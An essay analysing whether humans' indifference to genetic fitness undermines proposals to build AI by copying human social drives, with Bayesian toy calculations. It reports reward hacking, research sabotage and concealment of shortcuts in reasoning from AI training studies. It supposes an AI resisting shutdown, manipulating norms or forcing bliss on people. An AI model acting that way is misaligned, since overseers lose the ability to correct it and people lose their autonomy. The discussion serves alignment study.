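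Mowshowitz asks what we would have thought if humans had turned out to be devoted to their genetic fitness, and had stayed that way through the invention of farming, cities and contraception. Optimists would surely have cited this as a good sign for AI, and they would have been right to. If that result would have made us more hopeful, the actual one has to make us at least slightly less hopeful.

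That is correct as a matter of probability, but "slightly" may be the important word. Take two hypotheses, that minds usually miss the target of the process that shaped them and that they usually keep it. Suppose we begin by thinking them equally likely. Because of selection's special handicaps, humans would probably have ended up ignoring fitness on either hypothesis. With some invented figures:

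| | If minds usually miss the target | If minds usually keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humans ignore fitness | 99% | 90% |
| Chance that humans pursue fitness | 1% | 10% |

Humans' disregard for fitness is weak evidence that minds usually miss their target. It raises the probability from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. If humans had pursued fitness, as Mowshowitz imagined, that would have been strong evidence against the claim, lowering its probability to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%.

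The 90% figure matters most. If we think selection had a fair chance of producing fitness maximizers and use 50% instead, the same observation raises the probability to about 66%. Yudkowsky would presumably want a figure near 50%, since selection optimized for one simple thing over a very long time. But our ancestors had no concept of fitness, and rewards for reproducing came too late to learn from, so a figure closer to 90% seems more reasonable.

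A developer who copies human drives would still face some of those handicaps. Like evolution, the developer has to write the reward before the AI has any concepts and leave the values to form by learning. The human case is therefore somewhat stronger evidence about the copying proposal than about chatbots, but it is still not enough to show that failure is the default.

### Evidence from AI training

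Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting their thesis with an analogy to peacocks' tails and people's taste for ice cream instead of with evidence. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concedes that a loose comparison with evolution may have been among the best guides available in 2005, but argues that now we can train AIs and see what happens.

Some evidence from AI training looks rather like the design reading. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that it had passed. Then they trained it on real programming tasks where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave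 in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on tasks it carried out by itself.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The model learned very different things from the same reward, which counts against trying to settle an AI's values by choosing the reward alone. Unlike selection, though, the researchers could notice the problem, form a theory about its cause and fix most of it by changing a sentence.

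The problem can be hard to notice. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone reading the reasoning. But the penalty had partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts, and the share that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

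This matters for Pope's reply because developers can correct a learner only if they can see what it is learning. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It separately reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage its safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading.

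These results are better evidence for the weak conclusion than human evolution is. They come from AI systems, and researchers can repeat the experiments and change one condition at a time to find what caused the outcome. The results don't support the strong conclusion very well, because the outcome changed so much with the details of training.

The two models provide only indirect evidence about the copying proposal, because both learned first from an enormous amount of human writing and then from rewards for particular tasks, and neither had anything like Byrnes's compassion circuit. A more direct test would be to give a small learner a crude version of that circuit and observe whether the learner comforts an unhappy companion or, like some people, learns to look away.

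## The reply that human values are the target

If a learner with a crude compassion circuit comforted its unhappy companion, proponents of the copying proposal would call the experiment a success, whether or not the comforting helped the learner reproduce. Their reply to the critics depends on this change of target. Human drives failed to maximize genetic fitness, but they do produce humanlike values, which are what the developer wants.

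Suppose a chemist tries to make a strong glue but gets a weak one that peels off paper cleanly. This failure doesn't make the recipe less reliable, so someone who wants removable labels can follow it and expect the same weak glue.

On the reproduction reading, human drives are a recipe of this kind. Natural selection produced them long before anyone now alive was born. In a separate step, drives and experience produce values during each person's childhood, and the developer would depend only on this second step.

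The two steps are harder to separate in practice, because people can also learn to want things that lower their fitness, as viewers of Brazilian soap operas seem to have done. This is a failure only by the standard of genetic fitness, since imitating an admired heroine is ordinary human behavior. But it shows that experience can affect the step the developer depends on.

### Value formation in people

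Turner objects to calling this argument an analogy, because a child who grows up to love dogs is an actual instance of values forming in a generally intelligent mind. Someone who compares AI training with evolution, by contrast, hopes that what is true of one process is also true of a different one. In 2022, Turner called people the only observed instance of values forming in such a mind. Researchers have since seen language models pick up tendencies that nobody rewarded, so people are no longer the only relevant case, though they are still the only one that involves human drives. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by Pope, similarly argues that learning within a human lifetime is a much more informative comparison for AI than evolution is.

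The genome specifies a brain that learns most of its values during life, and among them, reliably, is caring about certain real things. Turner infers that some process between the genome and the adult produces such values, and that a developer can study it.

One commenter objected that developers are in evolution's position because they choose a learning method and leave it to set all the numbers in the network. Turner answered that the genome doesn't set the connections in an adult brain either, so developers are in the genome's position.

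Turner illustrates the argument with an imaginary alien who says that its people have solved the alignment problem. They built computers out of protein and trained them with fairly crude rewards, such as a signal for a certain kind of carbohydrate, and some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details, but it leaves a few billion of the computers behind. Turner thinks that many alignment researchers should then make studying them their top priority, and that we already have them, since the computers in the story are people.

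Unlike evolution, however, the aliens in the story meant to produce human values. Turner acknowledges this but regards it as a side issue, since the computers exist either way. That is fair if we only want to know whether the computers are worth studying. But if the aliens got the values they intended, they could control the result, and we have no evidence that anything controlled which values people ended up with.

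Pope had given a more provocative version in 2022, in an online discussion titled *What is the most significant way you have changed your mind*. He argued that human values came from a failure to match what evolution selected for, and that only humans have them, so a failure of this kind is the only process known to have produced them. He concluded that we should ask how to bring about a failure that leads to values compatible with ours. He also apologized for being a little sarcastic about the usual worries.

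A reader, Joe Collman, was suspicious of this because evolution had not been aiming at human values. Collman wrote that someone who sees a gun fire one bullet can expect it to fire another, but "I won't expect the second bullet to hit the first."

Turner agreed that evolution would usually fail to produce human values. A second run of evolution might well produce intelligent animals with very different social instincts. But Turner was thinking of the human reward system, which shapes values anew in every childhood. The values it produces are fairly similar from person to person, as the similar moral judgements of sixty societies suggest.

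Pope also mentions a second mismatch, between people and their own rewards. Most people would not want a machine that stimulated their reward circuits directly, even though it would give them far more reward than ordinary life. A critic could say that even the step from drives to values goes wrong, because people don't pursue what their drives reward. Collman thought it strange to call this a failure, since nothing had ever aimed at making people maximize their reward. Selection kept whichever signals raised fitness, given how animals responded to them.

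Collman's point helps the copying proposal, because the developer needs to know what values the drives lead to, not whether the learner tries to maximize its reward. But it also means that the developer can't infer the learner's values from the reward formula. Turner gives the example of a circuit that rewards the taste of sugar. A child would learn to like lollipops if they were the only source of that taste, and the same goes for chocolate or an electric current applied to the taste buds.

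### How much people's disregard for fitness should change our minds

Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that an AI with copied drives would learn humanlike values. Then someone points out that people don't care about genetic fitness. How much this should change our estimate depends on how likely people would be to disregard fitness if copying works, and how likely if it doesn't.

The two chances seem to be the same. People got their drives from selection, and whether those drives would also work in a machine makes no difference to what people want. If we call the chance *L* in both cases, the new probability is

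0.3 × *L* / (0.3 × *L* + 0.7 × *L*) = 0.3

The *L* cancels out, so the fact about fitness leaves the probability where it was.

It does affect a different claim, that a designer who picks drives to serve some target can get a mind that pursues that target. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 for this. Allowing for selection's handicaps, let the chance that people disregard fitness be 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. The new probability is

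0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725 ≈ 0.34

These figures are illustrative, and the fall would be smaller if we gave more weight to selection's handicaps. But with any reasonable figures, people's disregard for fitness is stronger evidence against a designer's ability to hit a chosen target than against copying drives.

A critic could object that *L* isn't the same in both cases. If learning turned drives into values more or less at random, people would almost certainly disregard fitness, and copying would probably fail as well. That would be a good objection if disregard for fitness were all we knew about people. But we can also see that children don't turn out at random. Once we know that, we learn very little more about how drives lead to values from people's disregard for fitness.

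So the 0.3 should depend on other evidence, such as how similar people's values are and how much of that similarity comes from their drives.

### Whether the drives succeed only by definition

"Human values" normally means the values that humans have. If people had grown up to love door hinges, we would call that a human value and say that human drives had produced it perfectly. So the drives' success at producing human values may be guaranteed by definition, in which case it doesn't count in their favor.

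One critic made this objection at length in an exchange with a more optimistic writer. The critic compared the argument to a card trick in which the magician looks at the card someone has picked and says it was the one the magician had hoped for, so there is no point in asking how the trick works.

The critic also doubted that the optimist would accept any observation as a failure. Empathy is common and good, so it counts as a success. Psychopathy is bad but rare, so most people still count as successes. Boundless compassion is good, but its absence in most people isn't a failure because nobody was aiming for it. Selfishness and rudeness are common, so they count as part of normal human values. Only behaviour that is both common and terrible could count as a failure, and a society with such behaviour would either collapse or stop thinking of it as terrible.

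The optimist replied that an anthropologist who had understood human drives 100,000 years ago could have predicted concern for one's own group, parental love and revenge. If this is right, the success isn't true by definition, because the prediction could have failed. But nobody made the prediction, and we are choosing what the anthropologist would have said already knowing the answer. The critic thought the anthropologist could have got much the same list without studying drives, by asking which behaviour helps people keep their influence among others of similar strength.

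The optimist also pointed out that people don't usually pretend to be kind for 25 years and then turn on everyone around them. The critic considers this weak evidence, because hardly anyone could gain much from such a betrayal. Some of those who can gain enormous power through treachery do take the opportunity.

The objection succeeds against the claim that human drives produced human values. It doesn't refute Turner's further claim that similar drives lead to similar values, because that could have been false. If it were, Turner says, parents would have no idea whether their children would care about dogs or paperclips. The critic accepts that people's behaviour could have varied more than it does, but doesn't think this matters for alignment. The limited variation has some bearing on the copying proposal, which depends on similar drives having similar results.

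To test whether copied drives actually succeed, a developer would have to define success before seeing the result. The criterion might be that learners help an unhappy companion when helping means giving up something they want, nobody is watching, and the companion can't repay them. People who had not designed the drives would then judge the learners' behavior. The developer should also train a second group of learners with different drives but the same experience. If both groups helped equally often, the copied drives would not be the reason.

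Comparable evidence about people is hard to get. The critic suspects that people are "not reliably lovely" when they face no lasting consequences, but few records exist of how they behave then, partly because a record can itself have consequences. People who go to some trouble to escape consequences are also probably not typical.

Collman suggested another test, which doesn't depend on anyone's list of good behaviour. Researchers would run a simple simulation of evolution twice and see how far the creatures from the first run would approve of the world that those from the second create. Collman doubted it would work at present, since very simple creatures might have no meaningful opinion about another world. For the copying proposal, it would be better to keep the drives the same and rerun only the childhoods.

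Turner expects people with somewhat different values to get along. Turner imagines a version of you who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. The two of you could agree to leave part of the galaxy to rabbits and another part to spiders. This seems plausible for spiders, but it depends on which rewards we swap. In Byrnes's circuit, changing a single sign would make your counterpart enjoy other people's misery as much as you enjoy their happiness, and you would hardly want to leave that counterpart a part of the galaxy with people in it.

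### Predictable values and chosen values

Turner and another commenter discussed the human case under Paul Christiano's 2022 post on where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's list of lethal problems includes the difficulty of getting an AI to care about particular things in the world when its training works through sensory inputs and rewards. Turner thought this problem must have a solution, because the human genome solves it every time a child grows up to care about other people or dogs.

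The commenter mostly agreed, but thought Turner had gone too far in calling the problem solved. It is one thing to produce a mind that cares about something in the world, and harder to produce one that cares about a specific thing. The commenter then divided the harder task into two achievements:

- There is a reliable mapping from the way a mind is produced to the specific things it cares about.
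- Somebody chooses those things, and the mind does come to care about them.

Humans are an example of the reliable mapping, but not of successfully choosing values, because nobody chose what people would care about. If we treat evolution as having chosen fitness, it failed. The commenter thought AI developers would probably need to be able to choose what their systems care about.

Turner was at first unsure why this mattered, then suggested that developers need a mapping they can steer towards dogs, rocks, cheese wheels or cooperation with humans. The commenter agreed. In the glue example, the recipe produces the same weak glue every time, but the chemist still can't make glue of whatever strength a customer requests.

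In a related discussion, another writer asked how much we learn from the reliable mapping. Everyone already agreed that a mind could care about the world, so we would learn only that such a mind is easier to produce than we thought. People's interest in sex is poor evidence of this, because sex produces a strong reward directly. Many people would also hate to be living in a perfect simulation, which is stronger evidence because they could not see or feel that they were in one. The writer thought this called for at least a small change of mind.

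The purest form of the copying proposal needs only the reliable mapping from drives to values. If a developer gave an AI the full set of human drives, a similar way of learning and a similar upbringing, and would accept any ordinary human character as the result, the developer would not have to choose the AI's values, so people's failure to pursue fitness would not be an objection.

But no one is proposing exactly this. Byrnes wants to leave out some drives, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also works backwards from the motives an AI should have. Byrnes's tentative favourite is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would then work out what to do next. People like this exist, so human drives can produce such a character, but the developer would have to make sure that they did.

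Byrnes suggests how this might work. Someone may take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children at school admire it, or because they love the films and that love becomes part of how they see themselves. Byrnes thinks the second route is an important way for nerds to come to want to find out the truth and share it, and would like to use it in an AI. The human evidence for this plan to choose a value is weaker, because parents can be fairly sure that their child will care about people but can't make sure of getting a scrupulous truth-seeker, even with many years of supervision.

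Turner also wants more than a copy, and hopes to understand how values form well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds or, with a small change to the process, one that presses green buttons forever. The same understanding could be used to build an AI with humane purposes. Studying people may be the best way to learn how to build such AIs, but the existence of people doesn't show that anyone can build them.

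Still, Byrnes's nerd is a much easier target than a mind devoted to cheese wheels, because the nerd is within the normal range of human character. The copying proposal requires some ability to choose the character that results, and it requires more the further that character is from an ordinary one.

This changes the earlier calculation. Suppose that copying has a 0.5 chance of success if designers can hit a chosen target and a 0.1 chance if they can't. If these two possibilities are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, as before. But people's disregard for fitness lowered the probability that designers can hit a chosen target from 0.5 to 0.34, so the chance of success is now 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.1, or about 0.24. It would have stayed at 0.30 if the plan didn't depend on choosing a target. So the reply protects the copying proposal from the objection only to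 the extent that the developer really is copying.

### Cruelty and rivalry

Developers want to choose which values an AI forms because human drives regularly lead to traits that nobody would want in a powerful machine. Turner claims only that what people come to care about is very regular, and a process can produce cruelty as regularly as kindness. Turner does not claim that, say, 95% of people form values we would want an AI to have.

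Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that we should align AI with human preferences, pointing out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Copying a more typical person wouldn't remove the problem, because cruelty isn't confined to unusual people. One commenter observed that most people care about a few others, much less about the rest, and not at all or even negatively about some. Many will harm people who pose no immediate threat once someone persuades them that those people are enemies. If Byrnes is right, the circuit that makes Mia want to comfort Leo would also make her enjoy an enemy's tears, so a faithful copy would reproduce both responses.

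Rivalry may be more dangerous than cruelty. *The Selfish Machine* describes natural selection as ruthlessly competitive and calls it plausible that even intelligent aliens would share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for dominance if they evolved the same way. Optimists about AI have replied that digital systems won't come from natural selection, so we have no reason to expect them to have these vices. A developer who copies the drives of an evolved species can't rely on that argument, at least for the drives that lead to competition.

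Even a good human value can be unwelcome in an AI. For example, nearly everyone believes they have a right not to be killed. An AI that learned to believe the same about itself might resist when its developers tried to shut it down, which would make the supervision that Pope relies on harder.

One proposed solution is to define human values as the moral intuitions that the great majority of people share. This would exclude the sadist's preferences and let the developer state the target in advance. But people also share some of their worst tendencies. Loyalty to one's own group is nearly universal, while the belief that everyone matters equally is historically recent and unusual. The definition might therefore include group loyalty but exclude equal concern for everyone.

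Pope would count it as success if an AI learned human values as well as people do, but another alignment researcher wants an AI that understands them better than people do. People often disagree with their own impulses, as when someone who enjoys a rival's failure is ashamed of it. A faithful copy would have both the enjoyment and the shame. We might hope that the shame would outweigh the enjoyment, as it sometimes does in people, but a developer would want to be sure that it would.

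The target is therefore narrower than "human values". It is more like the values of a kind person who cares little about status and has thought carefully about right and wrong. Some people come close to this, so it isn't an arbitrary point in the space of possible minds. But human drives produce such people much less often than they produce people who love their friends and dislike their rivals.

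## What changes when the copy or its environment differs from the original

A developer who wants an unusually kind AI has to change some of the human drives being copied, and the AI will live in surroundings no human has known. So a critic can grant that human values are the target and still object that the AI might not acquire them. Soares was already arguing this way by imagining an AI that cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness. Nobody in that example is aiming at fitness. Whether the AI would end up that far from goodness remains open, but a change in its drives or surroundings could cause that.

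### Editing the drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, which apply to enemies. This looks like a tiny change in the simplified formula for the compassion circuit, where the developer would make *f*, the factor that separates friends from enemies, positive for everyone. The tears that gave Mia +0.5 when Leo was her enemy would then give the AI −0.5. Byrnes expects sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning to be enough to make such an AI oppose bullies.

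Byrnes would also leave out many other human drives, such as lust, loneliness, play and the wish to make others afraid. He would leave out love too, although people sometimes say that an AI must love humanity. He thinks love works on much the same principles as the two rewards worth keeping, so a developer gains little by copying it separately.

Removing spite may damage the rest of the circuit. In Byrnes's theory, a learner works out how someone else feels by briefly drawing on its sense of its own feelings. A learner that has never felt spite might misread a man who is enjoying his rival's humiliation. Byrnes suggests that the AI may need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, or a way of reading feelings that doesn't imitate the brain.

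The formula also implies a side effect that Byrnes doesn't discuss. People usually get no pleasure from an enemy's good opinion, and may prefer to annoy him. If *f* is positive for everyone, the AI will find a swindler's approval rewarding, especially when a lot is at stake in dealing with him. By removing the pleasure in hurting enemies, the developer would also remove one motive for resisting them.

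Byrnes keeps both remaining rewards because sympathy alone could lead to an AI that straps everyone to a table and drugs them into bliss. In people, Approval Reward counters this by making them proud of being honest and of respecting what others want. But Byrnes finds its effects harder to predict than sympathy's, and their combined effects harder still.

### What a developer would still have to build

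Besides choosing the drives, programmers need the AI to have concepts of human emotions, labelled so that the reward formula can use them. The AI could have emotions of its own and learn to recognize them, as Mia does. Or it could form the concepts by learning to predict what people do in a large amount of video, and programmers could then find those concepts inside the network. Byrnes leans towards the video method. Writing the concepts by hand probably wouldn't work, because a concept like sadness consists largely of its connections to faces, voices and situations, which the AI has to learn.

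Either method would be easier with a detailed account of how human emotions and moods work. Nobody has one, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon. A complete wiring diagram of a human brain might make one possible, but interpreting the diagram would take an enormous amount of work.

The labels would also go out of date. Suppose programmers find the part of the network that responds to sadness. The AI keeps learning and rearranging what it knows, so a few years later the same part may respond to something else. The programmers could leave the label as it is or keep correcting it with new examples, but the AI will eventually meet situations in which the examples no longer capture what they meant by sadness. Byrnes dislikes both options but leans towards continuing to correct the label.

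The AI also has to use these concepts when it notices a person. Byrnes would copy the brain's method by getting the AI to pay attention to people and think about their feelings, and by making that attention somewhat rewarding in itself. Existing software can detect faces and speech well enough for this. But Byrnes can think of no other plausible method, so if the theory of the human circuit is wrong, the developer has no alternative.

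Finally, thoughts about people's feelings have to produce reward. Videos could do this for sympathy but not for approval, because the people in a video aren't reacting to the AI. For approval, the AI would need conversations with live people who ask it to solve problems and are pleased when it does. The developer could use software that recognizes particular people to choose whose approval counts, which parents can't do for their teenagers.

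The developer can't as easily choose how the AI earns the approval. If the chosen person is Hugh, he looks pleased every time the AI earns this reward, but the AI has been honest only some of those times. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because it is already learning to predict Hugh's reactions. Hugh's approval is then a proxy for honesty, much as sweetness was a proxy for nourishment.

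This is why Byrnes would rather start from an innate dislike of being confused. An AI that enjoyed understanding things would be excited by people who explain things, begin to admire them, and take pride in being like them. Byrnes is still unsure how parts of this mechanism work and whether it requires the AI to have human-like emotions.

### Caring about the wrong things, or only while it is weak

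Even if the developer gets all of this working, the AI might direct its sympathy at the wrong things. If its detectors overlook people, it could be as indifferent to them as people are to bacteria. If they respond too readily, it could use resources to promote the happiness of teddy bears. Human detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ about flies, and someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them because their friends do. Byrnes would tune the AI to respond only to people, and expects animals to benefit because most people want them to be well treated when this requires no sacrifice. This tuning would determine what the AI responds to at first, but what it cares about could later change, as it does in people.

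Byrnes was long unsure whether kindness can survive a great inequality of power, and he presents the question as a conversation between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters lying only as long as getting caught is conceivable, and a superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever detect. If it wanted people to admire it, it could brainwash them.

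The optimist replies that people care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes also worries about being caught in a lie by people who wouldn't much care, but hardly minds annoying someone by openly contradicting them. That looks more like pride in being honest than fear of disapproval.

This evidence is fairly thin because it comes from one person who describes himself as unusually scrupulous. Rulers provide a little more evidence. The pessimist notes that unchecked power corrupts people, and the optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for thirty years and stayed fairly humble. But no ruler has had as large an advantage over everyone else as a superintelligence would have.

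Parents may be a better comparison. A baby can't punish them or expose their lies, yet most parents treat their babies well. But parental love may depend on drives other than the two that Byrnes would keep. We might then learn little about the edited AI from the best human examples of kindness towards the powerless. Byrnes concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme difference in power, but only if it forms in the right way.

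### How strong should sympathy be?

Even if the AI has the right motives, one of them may defeat the others. Alignment researchers call one version of this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. When a rule or scruple blocks the plan an agent likes best, the agent looks for the most similar plan that is still allowed. An AI that wants everyone to be blissful but is too proud to break society's norms might slowly change the norms until they permit what it wanted. It could do this without deciding to, just as human cultures have changed a great deal with little forethought.

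Byrnes's optimist thinks the AI's pride would lead it to notice such a pattern and object. People's pride can extend to their whole lives, including their effect on the future, and an AI's could too. The pessimist answers that what feels admirable now may still matter more to the AI than what happens later.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever it gets a chance to do something dangerous. But it concedes that this doesn't remove the worry about unblocked strategies, so replacing human drives with something less human would not avoid the problem.

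Byrnes's optimist argues that the right balance must exist. Strong enough sympathy overrides everything else and leads the AI to force bliss on people, while weak enough sympathy has no effect, so some level in between should matter without taking over. The pessimist grants this but notes that the argument isn't airtight and doesn't show how strong the sympathy should be.

Some invented numbers show what is missing. Let *s* be the strength of the AI's sympathy. The AI multiplies *s* by how much happier an act would make someone, and acts if the result is greater than the cost to its other motives:

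- Helping a person with a problem makes them 10 units happier and costs the AI 2 units of effort. It helps if 10*s* > 2, so *s* must be above 0.2.
- Forcing the person into a machine that produces pleasant experiences makes them 100 units happier and costs the AI 30 units of wounded pride. It does this if 100*s* > 30, so *s* must be above 0.3.

Any strength between 0.2 and 0.3 produces an AI that helps people without forcing them into the machine. But we can't derive those limits from the optimist's argument. They depend on how strong the AI's pride is and what the AI can do, which a developer may not know.

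The range can also disappear. Suppose the AI invents a better machine that makes people 1,000 units happier. It will then use force whenever *s* is above 0.03, but it still won't help with ordinary problems unless *s* is above 0.2. No strength of sympathy leads it to help people without also forcing them into the machine. The developer could make the AI's pride much stronger, so no amount of happiness would justify force. But the AI might then look for ways to make people want the machine.

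Ordinary people don't put others into such machines against their will, so some balance evidently works, at least with human drives and the options people have had so far. Optimists find this reassuring, but pessimists reply that humanity may still be slowly moving toward doing so. Byrnes no longer thinks this problem is unsolvable in principle, but agrees that a developer could easily get the balance wrong.

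### Choosing drives for a target again

Human drives have led to recognizably human values billions of times, so an exact copy of them will probably do so again. Once the developer removes spite and strengthens pride, that inference no longer covers the whole design. The developer is now choosing drives for the kindness they are meant to produce, just as natural selection favored drives for their effect on fitness. Humans' failure to maximize fitness is then evidence that the altered drives might not produce kindness.

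Byrnes describes two arguments for trusting an AI with social instincts. The first is that if the AI were like people in every respect, everything we know about people would apply to it. Since it won't be, the developer needs the second, much harder argument, which explains how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions. Byrnes says this explanation would fill a textbook, which nobody has written yet. Some differences will also be accidental. Byrnes suggests that we may realistically hope to understand only the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of people's social behaviour, so the copy could lack other parts.

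In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes replaces selection with an intelligent designer called Ev. Critics of the evolution argument often say that selection failed because it was blind, and that explanation doesn't apply to Ev. Working 100,000 years ago, she designs humans to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns and sensible innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until they do well, and leaves.

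When Ev comes back in 2025, she finds people who care about the position of Jupiter and explore imaginary landscapes without leaving the house. Some dislike the appetites she gave them, so they take drugs that suppress hunger. She chose the drives with care and they worked in her tests, but she didn't foresee that people would keep learning and use what they learned to create options she had never tested.

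Ev's story is more troubling for the copying proposal than the original objection, because she could think ahead, as a developer can. Her target is still fitness, but the story hardly depends on that. A designer who wanted people to be kind could test some drives in a village, see them work, and return to find people being kind mostly to characters on a screen.

One objection is that Ev wasn't very clever, since she might have guessed that people would invent better sweets. Byrnes hopes developers will do better, but he expects some to be careless and thinks Ev's mistakes look obvious only in hindsight. Developers can also test and supervise an AI more closely than Ev did with humans. Byrnes favours testing but doesn't think it can provide high confidence. We have seen an enormous amount of human behaviour and still can't say what humanity will be like in the distant future.

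A better reply is that Ev started from scratch, while a developer who edits human drives changes parts of a design that already works. People already differ in how strong their drives are, so the developer can find people with very little spite and see what they are like. If they are sensible and kind, that supports reducing spite in the copy. If they are gullible, the developer would want to know that before writing any code. Byrnes has proposed a study of this sort, which would try to connect the large body of personality research with differences in innate drives.

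The human example can also suggest designs that nobody would otherwise invent. Byrnes admits that someone who knew a lot about algorithms but nothing about people would never try to make an AI honest by combining a dislike of confusion with a wish for approval. Byrnes is partly terrified of relying on anything so convoluted, but also partly encouraged, and wonders what other designs we have missed.

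So the developer knows more than selection or Ev did, but this knowledge becomes less useful as the changes add up. If one change has a 95% chance of leaving the rest of the AI's character intact, the developer may be willing to risk it. With ten such independent changes, the chance that none does damage is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Human variation also provides little evidence about drives that no person has had, or about combinations that have never occurred together. An AI with no spite, love or loneliness, whose admiration the developer controls with face-recognition software, is a much larger extrapolation than a slightly less spiteful human.

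### The same drives in new surroundings

An exact copy would avoid all these edits, but it would still have to learn somewhere. We can write the values a person ends up with as

*V* = *G*(*D*, *E*)

where *D* stands for the innate drives, *E* for the environment in which the person learns, *G* for the learning process and *V* for the learned values. The value generator is *D* and *G* together. If a developer copies both exactly, *V* can still come out differently because *E* is different.

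The evidence from humans covers many environments, from forager camps to modern cities, but only learners with human bodies and upbringings. A developer could reproduce only some of these conditions for an AI, which might also think much faster than people and make copies of itself. Raising the AI in a loving human family might help, but the family can't supervise it forever, and it will eventually go out into the world and keep learning there.

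Learners also change their own environment. A generation that wants *V*₁ will build a new environment, *E*₂, partly to get it. Their children then learn to want *V*₂ = *G*(*D*, *E*₂), and build *E*₃. The drives can stay the same while each step takes people further from where they began. Humans took thousands of years to get from stone tools to video games. An AI that learned and invented things faster could go through changes of that size before its developers had understood the first few.

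The changes may tend towards whatever triggers innate drives most easily. Byrnes points out that ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl all satisfy those drives more directly than what came before. People can refuse any of them, and plenty don't want to try cocaine, but cultures seem to drift in this direction over time. So far this has affected social drives less than the taste for sweets, because we still get most friendship and admiration from other people. Byrnes worries that charming virtual friends could change that. If it can happen to future humans, it can also happen to an AI with human social instincts, which might find simulated people much easier to make happy than real ones.

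The drives may change too. People already take medicine to change their appetite or attention, and an AI could edit its own code far more easily. Competition could also change the drives if companies replaced generous AIs with selfish ones that earned more. Byrnes thinks a well-designed AI would choose to keep its good motives, but admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

### Does the human record count after all?

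In the earlier calculation, people's disregard for fitness made no difference to the chance that copying works, because it was equally likely whether copying works or not. The same holds when people want what their ancestors wanted but get different results, as when a couple uses contraception to avoid a child they would never have wanted. But if new surroundings changed what people want, as Brazilian soap operas may have done, that tells us something about *G*, which the developer is relying on to produce good values in even newer surroundings.

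Let us say that *G* is steady if the same drives lead to much the same values in very different environments, and unsteady if they don't. We begin with a probability of 0.5 for each. Suppose that copying human drives into an AI has a 0.5 chance of success if *G* is steady and a 0.1 chance if it isn't. The overall chance is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

as it was before. Now we observe that people's wishes about family size changed a good deal within a few generations. Let the chance of seeing this be 0.4 if *G* is steady and 0.8 if it is unsteady. The probability that *G* is steady falls to

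0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

and the chance that copying works falls to 0.33 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.23. The human record therefore does count against copying, even though the developer never wanted an AI that maximizes fitness.

But family size isn't the only thing we can observe. Parents went on loving their children, and friends went on caring about each other, through the invention of farming, writing and cities. Let the chance of this be 0.9 if *G* is steady and 0.5 if it is unsteady. If we treat it as separate evidence, the probability that *G* is steady rises from 0.33 to

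0.33 × 0.9 / (0.33 × 0.9 + 0.67 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

and the chance that copying works goes back up to about 0.29. With these invented figures, the two observations nearly cancel out. A critic who uses the changes in people's wishes as evidence has to take account of what stayed the same as well.

A woman who wants two children instead of six has moved away from genetic fitness, but she may love the two just as much, and few people would call her values less human than her grandmother's. A developer should worry more about changes in whom people care about, which have also happened. Byrnes speculates that until some time between 1300 and 800 BC, realistic statues in the Near East set off adults' social instincts, so people fed and dressed the statues and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, a change in culture alone changed what people treated as a person.

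If Sotala is right that people still weigh children against other things much as foragers did, *G* has stayed the same. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, he concludes that an AI might keep its values even better than we do, because selection kept changing which traits it favoured, whereas developers can keep training for the same thing.

This part of the argument suits other kinds of AI better. Sotala has in mind an AI trained only to act on human values, which wouldn't have our competing desires. An AI with copied drives would have them by design. It would want people to be happy and also want their approval, and new surroundings could change which mattered more to it, as the better machine did in the sympathy example.

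### Locking values in or letting them drift

A developer who fears that new surroundings will change the AI's values might try to permanently lock in some of them, such as the wrongness of torture. Byrnes describes this choice as a dilemma. If the developer doesn't lock them in, nobody can predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and in its understanding of the world. If the developer does, the AI can't improve on them, and they may stop making sense as those changes happen.

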